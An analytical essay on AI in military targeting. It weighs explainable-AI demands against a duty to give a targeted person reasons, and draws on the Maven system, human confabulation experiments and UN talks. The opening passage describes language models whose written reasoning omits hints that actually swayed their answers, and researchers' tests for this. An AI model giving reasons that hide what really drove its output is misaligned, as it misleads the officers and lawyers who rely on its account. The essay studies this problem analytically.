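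Those figures come from keyword searches, which can mislead in both directions. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model's notes may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint did not affect the reasoning. Reasoning that omits the hint can also be faithful but incomplete. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. No single step would then be false, but the reader would still be misled about why the argument reached its conclusion.

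One hint in these tests was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The equivalent in a targeting file is a note that a general wants the man on the list. The language model might write an accurate page about the man's calls and journeys without mentioning the general. An officer who read the page would take it for an assessment of the evidence.

Armies could test whether a system's stated reasons are the real ones. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, to see whether the answer changed. An engineer could similarly change "met X on Tuesday" to "was in hospital on Tuesday" and see whether the system still recommended the strike. If it did, the recommendation probably did not depend on the meeting. But the published tests mostly use quiz questions. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) also point out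 in *Testing the Limits* that companies' own tests reveal little about how models behave in hurried military work, where people are inclined to defer to output that looks authoritative.

### A legal case written to order

Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, March 2026) reports that Claude ranks targets inside the Maven system, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way." The article, which Air Force Times also carried, names no source for that sentence. The Decoder, relaying the Guardian, makes a weaker claim, that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That is a different task from drafting a justification, since an evaluation can come out against the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed account that draws on unpublished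 Palantir documents, describes language models that answer analysts' questions and look for patterns. The only legal task it mentions for them is helping staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The claim that Claude drafts legal justifications is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

Software that drafts legal reviews of strikes would be in demand. An article in Lawfare reports that during the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, a commander's military judgment was no longer enough to approve a strike without a legal review. Commanders still take advice from judge advocates, the lawyers attached to their units, according to ABC 17 News. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Software that wrote the review and left the signature to a human would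 fit that description, and Lyngaas found that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the process an army may use AI.

If an army uses software to justify a strike on whoever the model has flagged, the draft will nearly always sound convincing, so it is weak evidence that the target is a fighter. If the software can write a persuasive case for 95% of the flagged fighters in the invented city and 90% of the flagged civilians, fighters make up 74.6% of the people with a persuasive case, compared with 73.6% of everyone flagged. A persuasive draft helps identify fighters only if the software sometimes fails to write one, and fails more often for civilians.

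A text written to fit a recommendation can still state a good justification, just as a barrister's argument can be right even if she would have argued the other side for the same fee. The victim could demand that the reasons in the text be true of him, and that someone on the army's side checked them and would have stopped the strike if they were false. If the draft says "carried rockets from the cellar at 14:10 on Tuesday, drone footage attached", and the officer confirms this by watching the footage, the reason becomes hers, whoever wrote the draft. If nobody watches the footage, the draft gives the army no grounds it didn't already have.

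An unread draft can mislead the army's lawyers and investigators who use it. A lawyer with 60 files to clear will find a fluent page harder to reject than a bare score of 0.92, although the page may contain no more information. Years later, a prosecutor trying to learn what the officer believed will find a full page of reasons in the officer's file and may assume she held them. A faithful, well-sourced draft can also be wrong. If software had written one for the school in Minab, it could have cited the military's outdated database entry.

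### People who invent their reasons

People also explain their choices with reasons that did not influence them. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. Nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered.

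In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. In a later experiment, Hall and Johansson covertly reversed two of people's answers in a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just marked.

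These experiments show that a fluent, sincere explanation is weak evidence of what produced a decision. An officer who approved her fortieth target because she had approved the previous thirty-nine could honestly believe that the man's movements had persuaded her. But the experiments do not show that soldiers usually invent their reasons, because little depended on the choices people made, the stockings were identical, and officers have training and written criteria.

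### The double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that critics hold machines to a standard people do not meet. A judge or an official gives reasons in a few sentences that name the considerations she found decisive. She could not describe what went on in her brain. A bank clerk may turn down an applicant partly because he is unshaven and sincerely cite his income. Yet some proposals for explainable AI would require access to the software's inner workings, and a committee of the House of Lords was willing to give up accuracy to get this in fields such as medicine and law. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of the kind people give one another.

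The reasons-giving objection largely escapes the charge because it requires considerations about the man, not access to the model's weights. An officer who saw him carrying rockets can give one, even if nobody understands how her brain works, and so can a system that reliably detects rockets in video. But the charge applies again if her stated reason played no part in her decision. Her reason is then no more faithful than the add-on's, and anyone who rejects the add-on's reasons has to explain why hers are better.

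One answer is that other people can cross-examine the officer, which helps when her answers lead to something outside her account that might contradict it, such as footage or an informer. A colleague can ask which night she means, who saw the rockets, and whether they might have been pipes. A language model can also answer follow-up questions, and the people with the swapped photographs could probably have gone on inventing details for as long as anyone asked, so the ability to answer is not enough. Cross-examination would quickly reveal that an officer who has only the score has no outside evidence to offer.

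If a colleague cross-examined her for ten minutes about each of 40 targets, it would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. According to CSIS, an American corps using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a famous targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people split the 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war, each would have 50, which allows about 14 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift, or seven if a second person has to question the first. The questions also have to come before the strike, because a month later she will have approved strikes on another 1,200 people, and her answers about this man will be guesses from his file.

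Another answer is that a person can commit to a reason. When the officer writes, "I approve this strike because he carries rockets," she commits to calling it off if he doesn't. What first inclined her to approve it then matters much less. A language model can produce the same sentence, but nobody can hold it to a commitment. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, separates trust that a system is capable and reliable from moral trust, which includes trust in its sincerity. A good record of finding fighters justifies the first kind, but it is no evidence of whether the reasons on the officer's screen are the real ones. Wood suggests that people should initially treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs, and a handler vouches for her dog without expecting it to vouch for anything.

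The officer's undertaking is worth something only if she would act on it. Someone who discovers that the rockets were pipes and immediately looks for another reason to strike was never committed to the first. At dozens of approvals a day, she may adopt the reasons on her screen without considering them. An army could test for this by inserting files whose stated reasons plainly don't support an attack, with a block that stops any strike from following. Airports similarly insert pictures of guns into X-ray images to check that screeners are paying attention. An officer who approves most of the test files is not adopting reasons at all. B., the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval, might well have failed such a test.

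Giving a reason commits a person to accepting it in later cases. An officer who decides on Monday that two calls a week to a certain number are enough to target someone has to accept the same evidence on Tuesday against an aid worker who phones that number to arrange deliveries, or admit that it was never enough. Courts use precedent this way, and it exposes bad reasons even when the people who give them are sincere. Software is often more consistent than people, since the same model with the same data and settings can give the same score every time. But the explanations it displays may not match the calculation behind the score, so two men with identical reasons on the screen may have scores of 0.92 and 0.35.

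A tired officer will not remember which reasons she accepted on Monday, and the officer on the next shift never knew them. Software could make her more accountable by showing her earlier strikes she approved for the same reason, and earlier cases in which a search cleared someone to whom that reason applied. Without such a record, the reasons she writes on one file don't limit what she may do with the next, and at that pace they deserve no more trust than those the add-on generates.

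## The case for explainable systems compared with the duty to give reasons

The software that displays reasons beside a score comes from explainable AI, a field that tries to make models' behaviour intelligible to their users and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did much to make known. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI in weapons. Most people who ask for explainable military AI want it to work safely and want someone to be able to correct it when it doesn't. They would want this even if a weapon only destroyed empty buildings. The reasons-giving objection concerns what someone can say to a person to justify killing him, and an army could meet either demand without meeting the other.

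### Four uses for an explanation

An army needs to test a weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can't do this unless engineers can tell them what the weapon will do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this is difficult with AI. Engineers can hardly apply the formal methods they use to verify other systems, so they rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture. For example, a detector might find 98% of the tanks in 5,000 test images, all taken in dry weather. If an explanation shows that it relies on the dust a tank throws up, engineers know it may miss tanks in the rain and mistake tractors for tanks, and they can test for both.

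Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, wants decision-support systems to go through the same legal review as weapons. But in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), she doubts that this review is enough for software that armies first try out in the field. She also warns that some systems keep learning, so the success rate their makers advertise may soon be out of date. If fighters misuse one ambulance, a system might start treating all ambulances as targets. An explanation could reveal such a change before it showed up in the error rate.

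Explanations may also help people predict and control a system while using it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes software that identifies ships seen through a submarine's periscope. The software can't classify one boat as military or civilian. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model, shows that a harpoon on the boat pushed the model towards classifying it as a warship. The operator can see that it is a fishing boat and discount the harpoon. This is a designer's scenario, not a trial with sailors, and some of the paper's authors work for Hensoldt, which makes military sensors. Still, it shows how an explanation could help someone overrule a machine for a good reason.

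Another hope is that explanations will help people trust a system only as far as it deserves. Suppose the ship detector is right in 88 of 100 cases. It relies on the shape of the hull in 80 cases and is right in 76 of them, and it relies on objects on deck in the other 20 and is right in only 12. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust every output equally. If a faithful explanation shows him which outputs rest on objects on deck, he can check those 20 himself.

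Finally, explanations can help engineers find the cause of a mistake and prevent it from happening again, but only if someone notices the mistake. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, asks how anyone would know to demand an explanation when an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. The same problem arises when an army kills a plumber and records him as a fighter, because its engineers don't know there is a mistake to investigate.

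These explanations go to testers, commanders, operators and investigators. The man in the invented case benefits if they make fewer mistakes, but nobody owes him the explanation.

### Why explanations may not help the soldier

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood supports research on explainable AI but thinks that armies expect too much of it. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) points out that many autonomous weapons have been in use for decades and contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles fly towards the radio signals that radar stations emit, and missile-defence guns mostly go by an object's speed and heading. Soldiers need to know when such a weapon will go wrong, but not why. Wood extends this to some opaque systems. The software that beat human pilots in DARPA's simulated dogfights was probably opaque, but he thinks there is little chance of attacking the wrong target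 in a fight between two jets.

Wood argues that explanations have "zero value" during an unsupervised weapon's mission because nobody is there to read them. Reading them beforehand can't solve this, since the army doesn't know exactly what the weapon will encounter. A list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a shorter list would leave out something important.

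Where a person does supervise the system, a poor explanation may mislead her. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a classifier examines a photograph of a dog. The heat map showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one showing the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A soldier used to reading such maps as justifications could easily accept one that supports an absurd conclusion. A fuller explanation might prevent this, but she might not have time to read it, or might need a computer scientist's training to understand it.

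Wood worries most that explainability will become a "check box". An army with an explainable system may decide that anyone with general training can operate it, when long experience with that particular system matters most. He compares this experience to knowing his dog, Buddy, who has six distinct ways of sniffing. One means that Buddy hopes there is food nearby, and another that he knows there is. Wood could tell a stranger that the sniffing gets faster and more frantic when there is food, but the stranger wouldn't know what it was faster than. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The ship's systems were not opaque in principle, and Wood blames failures of teamwork between people and machines and between units.

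Wood's case is strongest for weapons that attack objects. It is weaker for recommendations, because the person approving them can read an explanation. For supervised systems, Wood shows that bad explanations and poor training are dangerous, but an army could improve both. The Vincennes shows that a disaster can happen even with an understandable system, but understanding might still help when a system flags a man for reasons nobody knows.

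The comparison with a dog also depends on feedback. Wood learned what Buddy's sniffing meant because he saw, hundreds of times, whether there was any food. A tank crew can learn about a detector in the same way. But an officer who approves strikes on suspected fighters may rarely find out which of them were fighters. After 500 approvals she may feel that she knows the system well, even though she has had little chance to learn when it is wrong.

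Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to miss a real target rather than flag a civilian. But the Israeli officer B. said that the army lowered its threshold on days without enough targets. An explanation that outsiders can check is most useful when an army cannot be trusted.

In his later paper on trust, Wood adds that a system that gives no explanations may earn more trust than one whose explanations turn out to be wrong, because users know from the start that they have to judge for themselves. Thorough testing can also give them reason to rely on a system they don't understand. This weakens the argument that people need explanations to trust a system appropriately, but it doesn't give the officer any reasons to offer the man.

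### Judgment that runs out

Wood and Rebera want armies to train officers' practical judgment instead of relying on explanations. They begin from the rule that, other things being equal, nobody should deploy an opaque system. They treat judgment as a resource that is limited each day and that fatigue and stress use up. They argue that a commander should turn to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the decisions that need her, and only if simpler software or other people can't help.

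Suppose an enemy is massing aircraft, drones and troops but has not yet attacked. The commander can cope for now, but she expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If that happens, she might let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles and drones so that she can focus on everything else. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that shows how much judgment she has left, from 100 down to 0. If she has delegated any tasks, the meter should be close to 0 at the end of the day, because otherwise she delegated more than she had to. If an officer can't judge her own limits, her superiors should decide for her what to delegate.

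This rule is stricter than the practice that +972's sources described. Wood and Rebera also give a good reason for keeping a person involved, which is that people notice things that matter even when nobody has told them to look for them. For example, a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a person sees that the soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine and wonders whether to shoot him. No training data could cover every fact of this kind.

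However, the officer who has to read the meter is the one getting tired, and in a fast campaign her superiors will be tired too. Aiming to end the day near 0 is also dangerous. Wood and Rebera themselves say that people with little judgment left overlook information and make confused decisions. An officer who follows the advice exactly will make her last decisions of the day in that condition, with nothing in reserve for a surprise. For decisions about killing, she would do better to stop when the meter reads 30.

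The larger difficulty is that target recommendations may require more judgment than they save. Suppose an officer has 100 points of judgment to use each day, and examining a proposed target properly takes 2. If human analysts propose 30 targets a day, she uses 60 points. If a model proposes 300, she would need 600, so she can either examine 50 properly and ignore the rest or examine them all with a sixth of the care. Wood and Rebera's proposal therefore suits missile defence, where an interceptor takes over one of her tasks, much better than it suits a list of suspected fighters, which gives her more to do.

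Wood and Rebera's proposal also relies on trained intuition, which people often can't put into words. If an officer holds fire because something about the scene looks wrong, nobody is entitled to demand a full account of her hunch. But if she orders a strike because a man seemed to her to be a fighter, his family can learn no more from her than from the system's score. Trained intuition can therefore be a good reason to refuse a recommendation, but it can't justify accepting one. Wood and Rebera present their proposal as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards, so they could accept a rule that the officer must also have grounds for a strike that she can state.

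### Explaining the decision or the machine

Scott Robbins thinks that people who demand explainable AI ask for an explanation of the wrong thing. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be silly to require that children in general be explainable, because only acts that may harm someone need an explanation. Robbins says the same of machines. Software that spots a suspicious card payment need not explain itself, because the customer can confirm the payment. He lists weapons targeting, loans and criminal sentencing among the decisions people have in mind when they say that algorithms should explain themselves, and he holds that such decisions need a justifying explanation whatever process produces them.

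An explanation, in his sense, gives the considerations that counted towards the decision, so that a person can judge whether they justify it. A system's good track record is not enough to justify a decision. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept that doing so must have been right because she is the best surgeon in the world. A correct decision can also lack justification. If an algorithm labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, its explanation fails to justify the label even if he is one.

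This is close to the reasons-giving objection, but Robbins wants the explanation to go to the person using the algorithm, so that she can accept, challenge or overrule the output. The person affected often can't evaluate the explanation. A patient, for instance, can't tell whether the heat map of his brain scan supports the diagnosis. This difference matters less in war than it seems to, because the targeted man's protection before a strike is a colleague who can reject the reasons.

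Robbins adds what he calls a catch-22. To check a model's explanation, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if people know that, programmers can write those considerations into software as explicit rules, and nobody needs machine learning. So he would use opaque models only where no explanation is needed.

This argument understates the difference between recognising a good reason and writing a program that finds one. The officer knows that carrying a mortar tube counts against a man. No programmer could write rules that pick out a mortar tube in blurred video from every angle and in every light, but a trained model may do this quite well. The model can identify the tube while people decide what it means.

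The dilemma has more force against a model that scores phone records. If the army could say which patterns of calls show that a man is a fighter, it could write them down. If it can't, telling the officer that he makes short calls before dawn from three different masts gives her nothing to judge, because she doesn't know whether that pattern is typical of fighters or of bakers. She would have to find out, and then she would be relying on her own enquiries.

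Robbins does allow opaque software in some serious settings. He thinks a program that decides whether a mole might be cancerous doesn't have to be explainable, since a positive result leads only to a biopsy. The same reasoning works well for a flag that leads only to further observation. But even this use carries the risk he mentions in a note about software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest when the software doesn't report one. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the strike on Minab seem to have made a similar mistake.

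### Where the two demands differ

| | Explainability argument | Reasons-giving objection |
|---|---|---|
| To whom does the army owe something? | Testers, commanders, operators and investigators, for the sake of everyone the system might endanger | The person killed, and those who may ask on his behalf: his family, the commander and later investigators |
| When? | During design and legal review, in use, and after a fault | Before the strike, while someone can still refuse it, and afterwards when someone asks |
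| What satisfies it? | A faithful account of what the system responds to and when it fails | A fact about the target that makes the attack permissible, with evidence for it |
| Can proven reliability replace it? | To a large extent for prediction and trust, but not for finding the cause of a fault | No, although a good record can justify looking more closely at someone |
| Which systems does it concern? | Autonomous weapons and decision support, though nobody can use an explanation while an unsupervised weapon is on its mission | Both, but it is most pressing when an army attacks people whose status nobody can see |

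Two of these answers are open to dispute. Simpson and Müller would probably say that a system that lowers everyone's risk can be justified to each person by its record. And an army that wants to rely on proven reliability instead of an explanation has to be able to prove that reliability. Human Rights Watch doubts that trials of an opaque system can do this.

The last row also implies that a simple autonomous weapon may satisfy the reasons-giving requirement, while a strike on a man whose name a human approved may fail it. Suppose a commander launches an anti-radiation missile into an area where she knows the only radars belong to enemy air defences. The missile picks one of them, and no human approves that choice. The commander can still tell the radar's crew, "You were operating a radar that guides missiles at our aircraft."

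Two invented cases show how much the demand for explainable systems differs from the duty to give reasons. In the first, an army uses a readable scorecard, so its explanations are faithful. It flags a man, and the screen shows that he got 70 of his 91 points for attending the funeral of a mortar-team leader. Testers can see that the system will flag anyone who goes to such a funeral, operators can predict this, and investigators can trace any mistake back to it. The system therefore meets every requirement in the argument for explainability.

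The officer still has no justification to give the mourner. If 400 people came to the funeral and 60 of them were fighters, he is 15% likely to be one, and the others include the dead man's aunts, his old teacher and the gravedigger. Even if this mourner is a fighter, his fighting makes him liable, and the army doesn't know about it. The fear behind the case is realistic, since Viveros Álvarez warns that a system might link people to enemy fighters because they once studied at the same school.

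The officer can at least see that the reason is bad and refuse, as she could with any readable rule. If the screen had shown only a score of 0.91, she might have approved the strike. An explanation can therefore expose a bad reason, but it cannot supply a good one, which has to come from the facts about the man.

In the other case, a detector inside an armoured vehicle draws a box around a shape at the edge of a wood. Nobody knows what the detector responded to. The crew look through their own sight, see an enemy tank turning its gun towards them, and fire. They can tell the men inside, "You were in a tank that was about to shoot at us." The detector's opacity does not affect this justification, which would be the same if startled birds had drawn the crew's attention to the wood.

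Advocates of explainable systems still have a fair complaint. The detector may have responded to tracks in the mud, in which case it will miss tanks on a road, and a crew who have learned to look only inside its boxes may die. It may also mistake a tractor for a tank. These risks are reasons to test the detector further or replace it, but not to think that the crew wronged the men in the tank.

The verdict depends on what the crew saw. If they had fired as soon as the box appeared, they would have had only the detector's record to go on, even if footage later showed that the target was a tank. If they had seen only a blur and taken it for a tank because the box was labelled "tank", their own observation would have added very little.

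### What campaigners and states are asking for

Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for the UN's informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The briefing covers software that supports decisions to use force, but not autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty. Human Rights Watch asks states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have put several safeguards in place.

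One of these safeguards requires all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability usually means that people can use auditable records to follow how engineers built a system and how it reached a result. This requirement would address the explainability argument, as would the call for common practices on testing, legal review, auditing and reviews after an attack. None of these measures would stop an army from using the funeral scorecard, which is predictable, explainable and easy to audit.

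Other demands come closer to the reasons-giving objection. Human Rights Watch wants operations kept to a speed and scale that users can mentally handle, and wants states to ensure that people deliberate before using force. It also rejects self-imposed time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. These rules would make it possible to state reasons, since an approver needs time to find out anything about a man, but they wouldn't guarantee that anyone states them. The briefing also asks states not to substitute a probability for the judgments the law requires, which would rule out approving a strike on a score alone.

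Two further demands, openness about the role of AI and a right to remedy, concern what happens after an attack. With such openness, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family would have learned whether software helped to choose the target, but not what the Americans thought the car was. A right to remedy would help more if it let a family obtain the army's reasons for the strike as well as money. The most direct answer to the reasons-giving objection would be for approvers to write down, before a strike, what they know about the person they are about to kill, but the briefing does not recommend this.

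The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, held in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have gone on for longer and have produced a draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve therefore appears to fall outside it.

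Earlier drafts dealt with explainability directly. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the rule on reviewing weapons, listed "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" among the elements in the text at the time. These words had apparently been removed from that part of the draft by the March 2026 talks, since Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, asked states to restore them or put them elsewhere. The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a paragraph on measures to improve users' "functional understanding" of a weapon.

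Wood wants a handler to have something like a functional understanding of the weapon, which means knowing what it does and when it goes wrong. This would satisfy the arguments about prediction and trust. It wouldn't help engineers much in finding the cause of a fault, and it wouldn't give anyone a reason for attacking a particular person.

Militaries already accept some of this in their policies. According to Anneken and colleagues, the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require AI to be "traceable", meaning that technical experts should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data. NATO's principles include both explainability and traceability. The Pentagon's requirement concerns what engineers can understand and audit, and Wood thinks explanations help engineers most.

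States disagree about whether any of this should be binding. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States were among those opposing new binding rules because they consider existing law enough. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the group, warned that technology would overtake the talks if states waited. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that the group had to agree on its text by consensus. The group held the last session under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September, and the treaty's members are due to consider what to do next at a review conference in November.

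In the two invented cases, a rule that all targeting software must be explainable would permit the funeral scorecard and forbid the tank detector. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would forbid a strike based on the scorecard. It might also forbid the crew to fire at the tank, depending on what "basis" means, which the briefing doesn't define. If the basis of an attack is the evidence that justifies it, the crew can fire, because they saw the tank. If it is whatever first drew their attention, they can't, and neither can an officer whose drone crew followed up a flag for three days and then saw the man carrying rockets.
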